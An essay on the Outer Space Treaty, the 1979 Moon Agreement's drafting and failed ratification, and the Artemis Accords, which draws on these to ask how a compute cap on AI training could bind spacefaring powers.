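# The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords: what they show about binding the spacefaring powers

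## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the question it left open

The Moon Agreement is a 1979 United Nations treaty on what states may do on the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. Under Article 11, the Moon's resources are the common heritage of mankind, meaning that they belong to humanity as a whole and states are to share the benefits. Seventeen states were parties in May 2024. The United States, Russia and China, the only three states that have launched people into orbit, never joined.

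The Artemis Accords are a short 2020 text in which governments promise each other to follow certain practices when they explore the Moon. The United States leads the group. The promises are not legally binding under international law. As of 28 October 2026, 78 states had signed the Accords, but China and Russia had not.

The two texts raise the question of whether a rule for space must first gain the support of the capable powers. A capable power is a state that can itself do what the rule would restrain, with its own launchers or with those of companies under its jurisdiction. The alternative is that other states write the rule and join it, and the capable powers join later because staying out has become awkward or against their interests. In more than forty years, the capable powers have not joined the Moon Agreement. The Accords started with one capable power and other states then joined,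 but two other capable powers remain outside.

The answer is also useful beyond the Moon. Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to adopt a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the computing that developers may use to train AI models, or on the number of AI chips that anyone may hold outside supervision. They usually measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Several companies have announced plans for orbital data centers, which consist of AI chips on satellites powered by solar panels. Chips in orbit add to the FLOP total just as chips on the ground do, so anyone able to launch them could avoid a cap that covers only data centers on the ground.

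### Signing, ratifying and joining

A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification becomes a signatory, which shows that it means to join but does not yet bind it to the treaty's terms. The state accepts the treaty as law when it ratifies it, often after a vote in the national legislature. To become a party, it then deposits a document confirming the ratification with the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty's papers. A state that missed the signing can join in one step, by accession.

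A table in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a history of the Outer Space Treaty with its text, lists the dates on which states signed, ratified or acceded. France signed on 25 September 1967 and ratified on 5 August 1970, so it was only a signatory for almost three years. Bolivia signed on the first day, but the table lists no ratification for it. China acceded on 30 December 1983.

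A treaty has no legal effect until it enters into force, even for states that have ratified it. Its entry-into-force condition sets how many states must ratify it first, and sometimes which ones. The condition therefore determines whether the treaty can take effect without the states that matter most to it.

Governments negotiated the space treaties in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which works by consensus, adopting a text without a vote if no member objects. Any member, including a spacefaring power, can therefore block a text. A government that lets a text through can still decline to ratify it.

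A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not binding in international law. A government that breaks one may lose trust, and others may stop keeping their side, but it has not violated a treaty. The Artemis Accords are a political commitment, as was the agreement on weapons in orbit from which the Outer Space Treaty grew.

### Five articles

The Outer Space Treaty is the basis of space law, and 118 states were parties in October 2025, including the United States, Russia and China. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* contains the full text. Most of the later argument is about five of the treaty's seventeen articles.

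- Article I: all states may explore and use outer space freely, without discrimination, and may go to any area of a celestial body. They are to do so for the benefit of all countries, and exploration and use are "the province of all mankind". There is no mechanism for sharing anything.
- Article II: no state may appropriate outer space, the Moon or another celestial body, whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.
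- Article IV: parties undertake not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit, and not to station them in space in any other way. On the Moon and other celestial bodies the rule is stricter, with no military bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres. In Earth orbit Article IV leaves conventional weapons and military satellites alone.
- Article VI: each state answers internationally for the space activities of its companies as well as its agencies. Companies need authorization and "continuing supervision" from "the appropriate State Party". The treaty has no definition of "appropriate".
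- Article VIII: the state that carries a space object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, and the object's owner goes on owning it there.

A state that accepted a compute cap could apply it to orbital data centers, since Articles VI and VIII would support enforcing it on every satellite on the state's registry and every space company it supervises. But neither article sets a limit on compute, and the duty to supervise companies under Article VI does not require a state to forbid a large training run. The treaty also gives no right to inspect satellites in Earth orbit. Article XII lets parties visit each other's stations and vehicles only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity and after advance notice. A state outside the cap would keep jurisdiction over its own satellites. A cap that covers orbit would therefore depend on the consent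 of the states that launch and register satellites, which is why the history of Article IV is useful.

### What Washington and Moscow had settled by October 1963

For six years, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree about weapons in space. In early 1957, before the first satellite launch, the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile, declined. In September 1960, President Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. Soviet negotiators would agree to restrict space to peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short-range and medium-range missiles. Western governments replied that such a trade would upset the military balance.

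The Soviet position changed in 1963, after the signing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On 19 September Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union and the United States needed to agree on a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. He said that he knew the United States was willing and that he expected the two governments to keep talking privately, and he did not mention bases.

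The best evidence of how far the two governments had got is the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, the minutes of a top-secret meeting of senior American officials. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recalled telling Gromyko that there appeared to be "agreement in principle" on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. But Moscow had drafted a joint declaration that Rusk thought looked too formal, and the United States was "not thinking of a treaty". President Kennedy was wary of anything that resembled an executive agreement, and according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, he expected a General Assembly resolution to avoid problems with Congress. Rusk described the plan as "starting at the bottom of the ladder" of obligations.

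Much of the meeting was about control of the text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that other delegations would amend the resolution. Rusk answered that if the two powers had agreed on the wording, they could easily defeat amendments. Other countries might sponsor the resolution, perhaps Mexico for one side and Czechoslovakia for the other, and everyone would know who was behind them. According to the conclusions in the U.S. State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the text had to suit both powers, and they would reject any amendment that either could not accept.

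Nine days later the Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation. The order of its paragraphs follows the order of events.

The first operative paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) welcomes the stated intention of the United States and the Soviet Union not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in outer space. The second calls on all states, including those two, to refrain from placing such weapons in orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other manner. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty repeats these prohibitions almost word for word.

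The two powers had agreed on the substance of the ban more than three years before the treaty, but had given it almost no legal force. The arrangement did not provide for inspections, and the Americans planned a public statement that would let them reopen the question of verification or withdraw. The Pentagon had wanted to keep open the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit. Rusk refused, arguing that if Washington could not say yes when asked whether the ban covered all nuclear weapons, it should stay out of the arrangement altogether.

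Another gap in the resolution caused trouble within two years. In May and November 1965 the Soviet army paraded what it called orbital rockets through Moscow. According to *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), a US government position paper later released by the National Reconnaissance Office, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, three times. Thompson's complaint did not allege a violation. Dobrynin pointed out that the resolution did not prohibit developing or producing such weapons, and he accused the Americans of planning to study bombing from orbit in their Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a proposed military space station. He then gave an assurance that Moscow would keep to the resolution as long as others did. Washington made the assurance public, which helped to preserve the political commitment.

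Most of these records are American and show Gromyko's position as Rusk understood it. Gromyko's own speech and Dobrynin's assurance are consistent with them, so a serious misreading is unlikely.

The ban also required little sacrifice, which weakens any lesson about the order in which states agree. In September 1962 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, had already declared that the United States had no program to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. A 1963 policy paper in U.S. State Department records made this restraint conditional on Soviet restraint. By 1966 American analysts expected Soviet orbital weapons to compare badly with ordinary intercontinental missiles on measures including cost, reaction time and vulnerability. Both powers were giving up something that neither needed much. They could also watch each other without inspectors, because the Americans judged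 their tracking systems good enough to detect launches and devices in orbit. At the October meeting Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, added that few objects would be in orbit, and that 100 to 500 of them would be a reason to worry. Thousands of satellites are in orbit now. Low demand and easy monitoring do not carry over easily to AI chips, which governments and companies want very much and which look like any other payload from the ground.

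### From resolution to treaty

The United States pressed for a treaty in 1965 and 1966, and on 16 June 1966 it and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, but the Americans accepted the wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of outer space. By September negotiators in Geneva had agreed on most provisions. The remaining disputes were mainly about visits to each other's installations on the Moon and other bodies, how much a state had to report about its work in space, and how soldiers and military equipment could be used in exploration. According to the U.S. State Department, private consultations resolved these disputes by December. The General Assembly commended the treaty by acclamation on 19 December, and governments began signing it on 27 January 1967 in Washington, London and Moscow.

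Under Article XIV, the treaty would enter into force once five governments had deposited ratifications, including the three depositaries, namely the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. The State Department's dates show that requiring the depositaries' ratifications delayed the treaty's entry into force. East Germany ratified in February 1967, followed by Bulgaria, Niger, Czechoslovakia and, on 26 June, Hungary. If any five ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have taken effect that day among five states that could not put anything into orbit. Finland and Sierra Leone brought the total to seven in July, but the treaty was still not in force.

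President Johnson had ratified the treaty on 24 May, but the United States did not deposit its ratification until 10 October, the same day as the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Seven more states deposited theirs that day, and the treaty entered into force. The shared date suggests coordination, though the United States and the Soviet Union each faced little legal risk in depositing early, since a deposit would have had no effect until the other two depositaries made theirs.

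The condition did not cover every state that could launch, then or later. France ratified in 1970, and China joined in 1983, when it was already launching its own satellites. The two leading powers thus agreed on the Outer Space Treaty and bound themselves together first, and other capable powers accepted the existing rules later.

### Who owns what a machine digs up

Article II bars any state from owning the Moon. The treaty has no provision on mining or natural resources, so it leaves open whether someone may own ice or metal after it has been dug out.

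The treaty's wording supports two readings. On the first, extraction is a form of use, which Article I makes free to all states, and the ban in Article II applies to places but not to materials removed from them. On the second, a state that digs out a deposit and sells it has appropriated part of a celestial body "by any other means", even if it has made no claim. On this view, it would be odd to bar ownership of the ground but let whoever digs it up own it.

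The treaty's other articles do little to settle the question. Article VIII protects ownership of objects launched into space, including those landed or constructed on a celestial body, but raw ore is neither landed nor constructed there. A hut made of lunar soil would be a harder case. The argument that Article II forbids only *national* appropriation, and so lets a company take what its government may not, is weak because Article VI makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space.

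The treaty's silence on mining did no harm in 1966, when no state was about to mine the Moon, and none of the last disputes in the negotiation was about ownership. The gap was harder to close afterwards because, under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it and binds only those that do. A majority could have added a mining rule, but the United States or the Soviet Union could have rejected it while staying bound by the rest of the treaty. Both were equally free to stay out of a separate treaty on the Moon, which COPUOS took up in the 1970s.

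## 1970 to 1984: the Moon Agreement is written and the launch states stay out

United Nations delegates knew about the gap on mining long before they tried to fill it. In 1959 an ad hoc committee, the forerunner of COPUOS, listed the exploration of celestial bodies among the less urgent legal problems of space, because it thought settlement and large-scale use of resources unlikely in the near future. By 1970 governments had settled the urgent problems or were negotiating about them, and American astronauts had brought rocks back from the Moon.

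*The Moon Treaty* (1980), the record of the Senate Commerce Committee's hearings on 29 and 31 July 1980, contains detailed accounts of the next ten years by two American officials. S. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, had served on the American delegation for almost ten years and led it in 1979. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, had held his post for only ten months, but lawyers from his office had negotiated the treaty. Both men knew the American position well, but they knew other governments' motives only from the negotiations.

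### One draft for mining rules and one against

In July 1970 Argentina proposed an agreement on the natural resources of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Its delegates argued that the use of those resources had already begun and that the Outer Space Treaty had no specific rules for it. The first article of their draft made the resources the common heritage of mankind. The phrase was also used in UN talks on the deep seabed, and in December 1970 the General Assembly applied it to the minerals there. COPUOS took no action on the Argentine draft.

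In 1971 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the General Assembly to take up a treaty on the Moon, and in June his government submitted a draft that contained little about natural resources. A Soviet delegate later explained that the draft's basic purpose had been to exclude any regime for exploiting them. The draft covered only the Moon, and the Americans feared that one clause would keep private companies from working there. In November the Assembly asked COPUOS to consider a Moon treaty, and Brazil proposed adding the common heritage principle to the Soviet text.

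Owen testified that the United States saw no urgent need for a Moon treaty in 1972 or later in the talks. It already believed that the freedom to use space in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty included mining. But it knew that some governments and lawyers disagreed, and the Soviet draft gave it a chance to get its own reading into a treaty. In April 1972 the American delegation introduced a text under which the Moon's resources "shall be the common heritage of all mankind". The text also mentioned the need to encourage investment, and it provided for a conference on mining rules that might meet after mining had begun, so that no government could argue that mining had to wait for the rules.

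The American negotiators thought the phrase committed them to very little. They understood it to restate what the Outer Space Treaty already provided on sovereignty and free access, and to add that states should try to agree on rules for mining. American opponents of the Moon Agreement attacked the phrase in 1979, seven years after it appeared in an American draft.

The United States and the Soviet Union had privately agreed on the 1963 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but they argued about mining in a committee that grew from 28 members to 37 in 1974 and 47 in 1977. China was not a member, and it requested and received observer status only at the session that completed the text.

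Most of the members had no rockets. According to Hosenball, they saw the earlier space treaties as agreements between the space powers for their own benefit. The 1968 agreement on rescuing astronauts gave them nothing, and the liability convention only promised them compensation if someone else's spacecraft harmed them. In the new treaty, only the article on sharing the Moon's resources offered them anything.

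### The dispute over "common heritage"

Hosenball blamed the delay from 1973 to 1979 on the Soviet Union, which would not accept the words "common heritage". Its delegates called the phrase philosophical rather than legal. They argued that only states could hold rights in international law, so "mankind" could not own anything. They also argued that celestial bodies were open to common use by all states but were not their joint property. In 1976 they rejected any arrangement that would put a body above states in charge of space activities.

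On 17 April 1973 the United States proposed that the property clause bar ownership of natural resources "in place", meaning still in the ground. Two days later its representative explained that a miner could own the material after removing it, whether or not an international regime existed yet. India, Italy and other states proposed a moratorium, which would have banned mining until the regime was ready. COPUOS did not adopt any of the moratorium proposals, and the American delegation repeatedly said it would not accept a moratorium.

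Informal talks in 1978 ended the deadlock and produced a text that delegates called the Austrian draft, although Hosenball described it as a compilation of many delegations' proposals. The Soviet delegates were now willing to accept "common heritage", but only with a clause under which the phrase found its expression in the treaty's own provisions. Developing countries disliked the clause but accepted it to secure Soviet support. The Soviet Union also agreed that the treaty would cover other celestial bodies, and dropped the clause on private companies that had worried the Americans. The main American concession was to accept weaker duties to notify others in advance, qualified by phrases such as "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

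COPUOS approved the text on 3 July 1979, according to Dula, a Houston lawyer who wrote a law review article on the treaty. The General Assembly, which had encouraged the work in seven annual resolutions, commended the text in resolution 34/68 on 5 December, and signing began on 18 December. Hosenball reminded the senators that consensus on the text did not commit any government to join.

### Article 11, paragraph by paragraph

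The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) contains the resolution and the full text of the agreement. The agreement's rules on the Moon also apply to the solar system's other celestial bodies, except Earth, and to orbits around them. Article 11, on resources, has eight paragraphs.

- Paragraph 1: the Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind. The principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", and particularly in paragraph 5.
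- Paragraph 2: no state may appropriate the Moon. This repeats Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.
- Paragraph 3: the surface, the subsurface and natural resources in place cannot become the property of any state, organization, company or person. Building a station on the Moon does not make anyone the owner of the ground under it.
- Paragraph 4: parties have the right to explore and use the Moon on a basis of equality.
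- Paragraph 5: parties undertake to establish an international regime to govern the exploitation of the resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".
- Paragraph 6: parties are to report any natural resources they discover, as far as is feasible and practicable.
- Paragraph 7: the regime's main purposes are to include orderly and safe development, rational management, more opportunities to use the resources, and equitable sharing of the benefits among all parties. The sharing must give special consideration both to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.
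- Paragraph 8: all activities with the Moon's resources must be compatible with those purposes, and with Article 6, which lets parties collect samples for science and use lunar materials to support scientific missions.

The ban on ownership took effect at once for every state that joined. Paragraph 3 names companies and individuals as well as states, which removed the argument that the Outer Space Treaty forbids only national appropriation. Other articles immediately barred parties from threatening or using force on the Moon and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit around it. Parties also had to report every thirty days on missions lasting more than sixty days, protect the environment and avoid interfering with one another.

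Article 11 postponed nearly everything a mining company would need to know, including who may mine which site, who would give permission, what a miner would pay and how large a share other countries would receive. Owen read "international regime" as a set of new rules, possibly including a new organization. He also maintained that paragraph 5 obliged a party only to negotiate in good faith, leaving it free to reject the result and go on mining alone. The wording supports him less than he suggested, since parties "undertake to establish" the regime, which is more than a promise to attend a conference. But no government can be forced to ratify a second treaty, and Owen promised that any such treaty would go to the Senate.

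The text is ambiguous about whether exploitation is allowed before the regime exists. Leigh Ratiner, the Washington lawyer who led the American opposition, argued that it contained an implied moratorium. Because the regime was to govern exploitation as it was "about to become feasible", he inferred that the regime had to come first. He also pointed out that paragraph 4 gives a right to "exploration and use" without mentioning exploitation, and that the only explicit permission to use lunar material is for scientific missions.

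Owen's reading, that the Agreement allowed mining before the regime existed, is the better one. COPUOS had considered proposals for a moratorium and left them out. Paragraph 8 applies to all activities with resources, and according to Owen the drafters included it to cover mining in that period. The words "in place" would also have little purpose if nobody could remove anything. But under this reading, a company would have had to mine in a way compatible with "equitable sharing" without knowing what share was equitable.

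The Moon Agreement does not cover Earth orbit. COPUOS recorded this understanding in its 1979 report, and Owen told the subcommittee that a solar-power satellite orbiting Earth would therefore fall outside the treaty. A data center in Earth orbit would fall outside it for the same reason.

### The L5 Society's campaign

Americans who hoped to live and work in space attacked the treaty before the General Assembly had voted on it. Hudson (1979) claimed in *Whose Moon Is It*, an article in a September newsletter on commercial space, that COPUOS had told private firms they could not mine the Moon, but admitted that the committee had perhaps not said so in "that many words". On 6 September Ratiner testified before a House subcommittee on behalf of the L5 Society, a group that wanted to build colonies in space. The statement printed in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House* (Ratiner 1979)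 warned Congress against signature.

The society had about 4,000 members and was based in Tucson, Arizona. Its president, Gerald Driggers, later told senators that members had contributed tens of thousands of dollars of their own money to the campaign. Ratiner had been the chief American negotiator on deep-sea mining at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea until January 1977.

Multinational Monitor (1980), a magazine about large corporations, drew attention to Ratiner's work for the Kennecott Copper Corporation. Ratiner told the Senate that he was not representing any ocean mining company and that the society had neither sought nor received corporate money for the campaign. Mining companies were represented at the hearings by Marne Dubs, a vice president of Kennecott's development company, who testified for the American Mining Congress that the treaty could hold back private investment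 in space.

By January 1980 the campaign was claiming results. An advertisement in the society's magazine, L5 News (1980), reported that Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the chairman and the senior Republican of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had written to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asking him to renegotiate the treaty. It also claimed that Larry Winn, the senior Republican on the House science committee, had refused to deliver a speech in favor of the treaty at the United Nations. In March, L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) named five members of the Foreign Relations Committee, including Church and Javits, who had serious reservations about the treaty.

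The lobby was reporting its own success, but the government's behavior partly supports its account. Owen told the subcommittee that an interagency task force was reviewing the treaty because of the recent criticism and he did not expect a decision until the following year. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can defeat one if all 100 vote. The chairman of the responsible committee was asking for renegotiation, so President Carter had little reason to sign in an election year.

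### Hosenball's case for the treaty

Hosenball first argued that the American delegation had stated its understanding of the text many times in the official record and no one had contradicted it. In his view this established as a matter of law that states could remove and exploit resources, that no moratorium applied and that private companies could do the work. The chairman, Adlai Stevenson, later asked Owen whether it was safe to rely on this reasoning, since the United States had never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the rules on interpretation. Owen replied that those rules bound states anyway as customary law. He added that lawyers turn to the negotiating history when the text is ambiguous, and that it does not replace the text.

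Hosenball also thought that the Moon Agreement would give miners more security than they had under the Outer Space Treaty. He compared it with mining on public land in the United States, where a prospector stakes out a site, files its location with an office and has to keep working it, but does not own the land. On the Moon, a state would report the location of its station to the UN Secretary-General and use only the area it needed, and other parties could not interfere with its work. He concluded that the operator would have the equivalent of an exclusive privilege to mine the site.

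Senator Harrison Schmitt of New Mexico, a geologist who had walked on the Moon in 1972, was not convinced. He said that investors in a mine need to know it contains enough ore for decades, so they need a boundary around the ore as well as the machines. Under the treaty, a competitor might set up next door and take the reserves that had justified the investment. Hosenball answered that whoever was there first would have a de facto claim. Schmitt replied that this had better be clear. He had the stronger position, because Article 9 limits a station to the area it needs and does not mention ore reserves. Hosenball also admitted that nobody on the negotiating team had mining experience and that, as far as he knew, it had no outside advisers.

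His other arguments were more practical. The treaty would require the Soviet Union to report its activities, shelter astronauts in distress and keep out of the way of other missions, all of which the United States would do even without a treaty. A party could give notice of withdrawal one year after the treaty took effect and leave a year later. On the uncertainty, he pointed out that companies had invested in North Sea oil even though the British government took a 50 percent stake.

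Owen set out the arguments on both sides without choosing between them. Supporters feared that if the United States stayed out, other countries would still write the mining rules, and the rules would be worse. The task force had asked aerospace and mining companies for their views, and about half of those that replied thought the treaty would discourage private exploitation. The other half would accept it if the United States attached declarations drafted by a section of the American Bar Association, including one on the meaning of common heritage.

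### Ratiner's case against it

Ratiner based his case on the political meaning of "common heritage" rather than its legal meaning. He said the political meaning was already fixed, because some 150 governments had spent twelve years defining it in the talks on the law of the sea. He had sat through much of that negotiation, and he listed what the phrases in Article 11 had come to mean there. "Equitable sharing" meant international taxes on miners and a duty to hand over their technology. "Rational management" meant limits on production, to protect developing countries that exported the same minerals. An international organization would grant or refuse permission to mine and could also mine for itself.

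Ratiner also answered Hosenball's comparison. An American prospector on public land paid the government nothing for the mineral rights, kept them as long as $100 worth of work was done on the claim each year, and could eventually buy the land. A miner on the seabed would receive a temporary permit with many conditions. Ratiner expected a Moon regime to resemble the seabed rules much more than the American ones.

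He thought the damage would begin long before any second treaty, because no prudent executive would put one or two billion dollars into a mining venture while diplomats were still negotiating the terms on which it could operate. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, was skeptical when Schmitt made this claim. He pointed out that American taxes could also change and that no investor knew what they would be in ten years. He also doubted that the seabed talks had frightened off investors, since nobody at the time had quite worked out how to make money from the seabed.

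Supporters had suggested as a model for the Moon Intelsat, which ran international communications satellites and gave members influence according to their economic stake. Ratiner rejected the comparison because Intelsat did not compete with anything that developing countries sold, and because those countries would no longer accept an organization in which the United States had so much influence. He also doubted that the United States could join and rely on withdrawing later. It had rarely managed to leave an international organization that it disliked, he argued, and leaving would be more embarrassing than refusing to join.

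Stevenson asked whether other countries might go ahead without the United States. Ratiner saw virtually no chance that many technically capable countries would ratify if the United States did not. He expected developing countries to join, because the treaty would help them politically. He also thought the United States would have more bargaining power outside the treaty, since nobody would seriously try to regulate lunar mining without the country that had nearly all the technology.

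As a way out, Ratiner proposed a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would define common heritage as free access for all, first come, first served. Under his plan, the United States would refuse to ratify the Agreement until it had this protocol. When Stevenson pressed him, Ratiner admitted that he did not expect other countries to agree to it in the foreseeable future. The proposal was in effect a refusal, and he told the subcommittee that the best result for business would be to "kill this treaty dead".

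The two sides agreed on more of the law than their exchanges suggest. Owen accepted that developing countries might press for seabed-style rules, and Ratiner accepted that the Moon rules might differ from the seabed ones. They disagreed over how likely the seabed result was to be repeated on the Moon. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), a summary by Ratiner's office, reports that Richard Darman of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, who testified on the second day, identified this as a central point. Eilene Galloway, a space law expert who had prepared a study for the committee, thought a regime like Inmarsat, the organization for ship communications by satellite, was entirely possible. No one could test these predictions, because the mining conference was, by Owen's estimate, fifteen to thirty years away.

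The November 1980 election ended the matter before the task force's work led to a signature. An article on the website of the National Space Society, which the L5 Society later merged into, quotes officials calling the treaty a "dead issue" under President Reagan and cites a consensus that the Foreign Relations Committee would have rejected it anyway. It also claims that the Carter administration had favored approval. Owen's testimony does not go that far, although he mentioned an "original feeling about the treaty" that the review might change.

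### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

The Soviet Union's reasons for never signing are harder to establish. It had asked for a Moon treaty, blocked it for years over one phrase and then let it pass with a qualification it had worded itself. The American officials reported Soviet objections up to 1979, but these explain the delay in COPUOS better than the later refusal to join. Owen believed that Moscow regarded the final version of "common heritage" as a political idea without specific legal content. If he was right, the phrase alone was not much of an obstacle to signing.

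Three features of the treaty could have put Moscow off, though this is inference. The first draft was meant to keep a mining regime out, but the final text included a commitment to create one. The treaty also added reporting duties designed partly with the secretive Soviet space program in mind; Hosenball recalled that other countries pushed hard for information because they knew very little about Soviet plans. Finally, Article 15 drops the Outer Space Treaty's condition of reciprocity for visits to stations on the Moon, so a state with no station of its own could ask to visit a Soviet one.

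The American hesitation probably mattered too. Hosenball presented the duties to report and not to interfere as a way to bind the Soviet Union to what Americans already did. If the Soviet Union joined and the United States stayed out, the Soviet Union would have accepted those duties without getting the same legal promises from its only rival on the Moon. By July 1980 it knew that the United States had postponed its decision, and it lost nothing by waiting.

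The behavior of Soviet allies also suggests that Moscow did not want the Moon Agreement to succeed. Four of them had been among the first five states to ratify the Outer Space Treaty, but the only Warsaw Pact ally to sign the Moon Agreement was Romania, which often acted independently in foreign policy, and it never ratified. Schmitt had worried that the Soviet Union would side with the developing countries and present itself as the protector of the new regime, but it did not.

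### Which explanation fits best

The treaty's terms on resources do not fully explain its failure, though they are the usual explanation. The United States obtained most of what it had asked for in 1972 and 1973. The treaty included the American "in place" wording, contained no explicit moratorium and left private companies free to work on the Moon under their government's supervision. Owen interpreted the text as preserving a party's right to mine regardless of what the later conference decided. The weak point was the commitment to a future negotiation on stated purposes, and how dangerous that looked depended on what people expected the other negotiators to do.

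Those expectations came from the law of the sea. By 1980 the draft seabed rules included an international authority with its own mining arm, limits on production and compulsory transfer of technology. Governments did not soften these rules until 1994. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention because of its seabed provisions, which shows that the objection went beyond the Moon.

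Owen reasonably objected to the comparison between the Moon and the seabed. Countries with mines on land had pressed for limits on seabed production because the metals would compete with theirs, whereas NASA's experts expected lunar material to be useful mainly for building things in space. Ratiner answered that developing countries would still not accept a system for the Moon that differed greatly from the way they controlled mining at home. The quarrel over the seabed explains why a phrase that had attracted little attention in 1972 met American opposition in 1979.

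Lobbying by the L5 Society and Ratiner made that worry a political problem for the treaty. Without it, a treaty that COPUOS had approved by consensus might have reached the Senate with little notice. But lobbying in Washington cannot explain why the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain and China also stayed out. France signed in January 1980 and India in January 1982. Both could already launch satellites when they signed, but neither ratified.

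Mining was a distant prospect for all of them. NASA estimated that someone might be able to demonstrate the technology between 2000 and 2010, after spending at least as much as the Apollo program had cost. Frosch described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference", and representatives of two professional societies for space engineers told the subcommittee that there was no hurry to ratify. Because mining was so far off, COPUOS had found it easier to agree on a text, since nobody lost anything by postponing the hard questions. Later, it also meant that governments had no pressing reason to take on new duties.

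The Outer Space Treaty had immediately given each superpower a legal promise that its rival would keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The Moon Agreement's largest benefit, a share in mining, went mainly to states that could not mine, and would come at an unknown date. This lack of immediate gain is consistent with all the launch states staying out. The law of the sea and the L5 campaign explain why the United States, which had helped to write the Moon Agreement, became openly hostile to it.

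### Five ratifications

Under Article 19, the treaty would take effect thirty days after any five states had ratified it, whereas the Outer Space Treaty had required ratification by specific governments. The UN Secretary-General was the Moon Agreement's depositary.

The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, the depositary's table of signatures and ratifications, gives the dates.

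| State | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 23 April 1980 | 26 May 1981 |
| Uruguay | 1 June 1981 | 9 November 1981 |
| Chile | 3 January 1980 | 12 November 1981 |
| Netherlands | 27 January 1981 | 17 February 1983 |
| Austria | 21 May 1980 | 11 June 1984 |

The Moon Agreement entered into force on 11 July 1984, more than four and a half years after it opened for signature, whereas the Outer Space Treaty had taken less than nine months. None of the five states that had ratified the agreement could launch a spacecraft. The Netherlands came closest, as a member of the European Space Agency, whose Ariane rocket had first flown in December 1979.

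If the drafters had copied the 1967 treaty's condition for entry into force, the Moon Agreement would still not have taken effect. Their simpler condition brought it into force with five ratifications, but it regulated lunar mining only among states that could not reach the Moon and so did not need a mining regime. It placed no legal duty on the United States or the Soviet Union.

A treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty if general practice turns it into customary law. Owen thought this had already happened to the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation. He did not expect it to happen easily to a space rule that a state with a significant role in space had explicitly rejected. On that view, the Moon Agreement's promise of an international regime could not easily bind the launch states through custom while they opposed it.

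Under Article 18, the question of reviewing the treaty would go on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after entry into force, in 1994. After five years, a third of the parties could request a review conference, which would be held if a majority agreed. The conference would have to consider the promised mining regime.

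## 1984 to 2020: failed repairs and national mining laws

Neither route to a review under Article 18 changed the Moon Agreement. Nine states were parties by the end of 1994, so three could have requested a review conference and five could have approved it, but no conference met. The states whose objections mattered were not parties, and under Article 17 an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

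When the question of revising the Moon Agreement reached the General Assembly in 1994, COPUOS, whose members included the United States, Russia and China, recommended that the Assembly take "no action at the present time". The Assembly noted this advice in its resolution of 9 December, *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (UN General Assembly, 1994), and nobody asked for a vote (United Nations, 1995). In the same resolution, the Assembly invited states to consider joining the space treaties, including the Moon Agreement.

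Thirteen more states slowly joined the Moon Agreement after the first five, according to the depositary's list. Pakistan and Australia joined in 1986, Mexico in 1991, Morocco in 1993 and Kazakhstan in 2001. Belgium, Peru and Lebanon followed between 2004 and 2006, and Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela between 2012 and 2016. Armenia acceded on 19 January 2018 and was still the most recent party on the list in January 2025. Saudi Arabia had withdrawn by then, which left seventeen parties.

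None of the thirteen had an orbital rocket of its own. Belgium had a share in Europe's Ariane through the European Space Agency. The Baikonur launch site is in Kazakhstan, but Russia operates it.

### Advertising the treaty

In 2007 a working group of COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee agreed to look at why so few states had joined the Moon Agreement. Seven of the thirteen parties at the time (Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and the Philippines) responded with the *Joint statement on the benefits of adherence to the Agreement* (COPUOS, 2008). They reported that some governments regularly questioned whether the Agreement was part of international law or had the same standing as the other four UN space treaties.

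Most of the benefits they listed were modest. Everyone on the Moon would count as an astronaut and have the protection of the rescue agreement. In an emergency, parties could use each other's equipment. The ban on owning the lunar surface helped governments dismiss the "idle claims" to property that had appeared in recent years.

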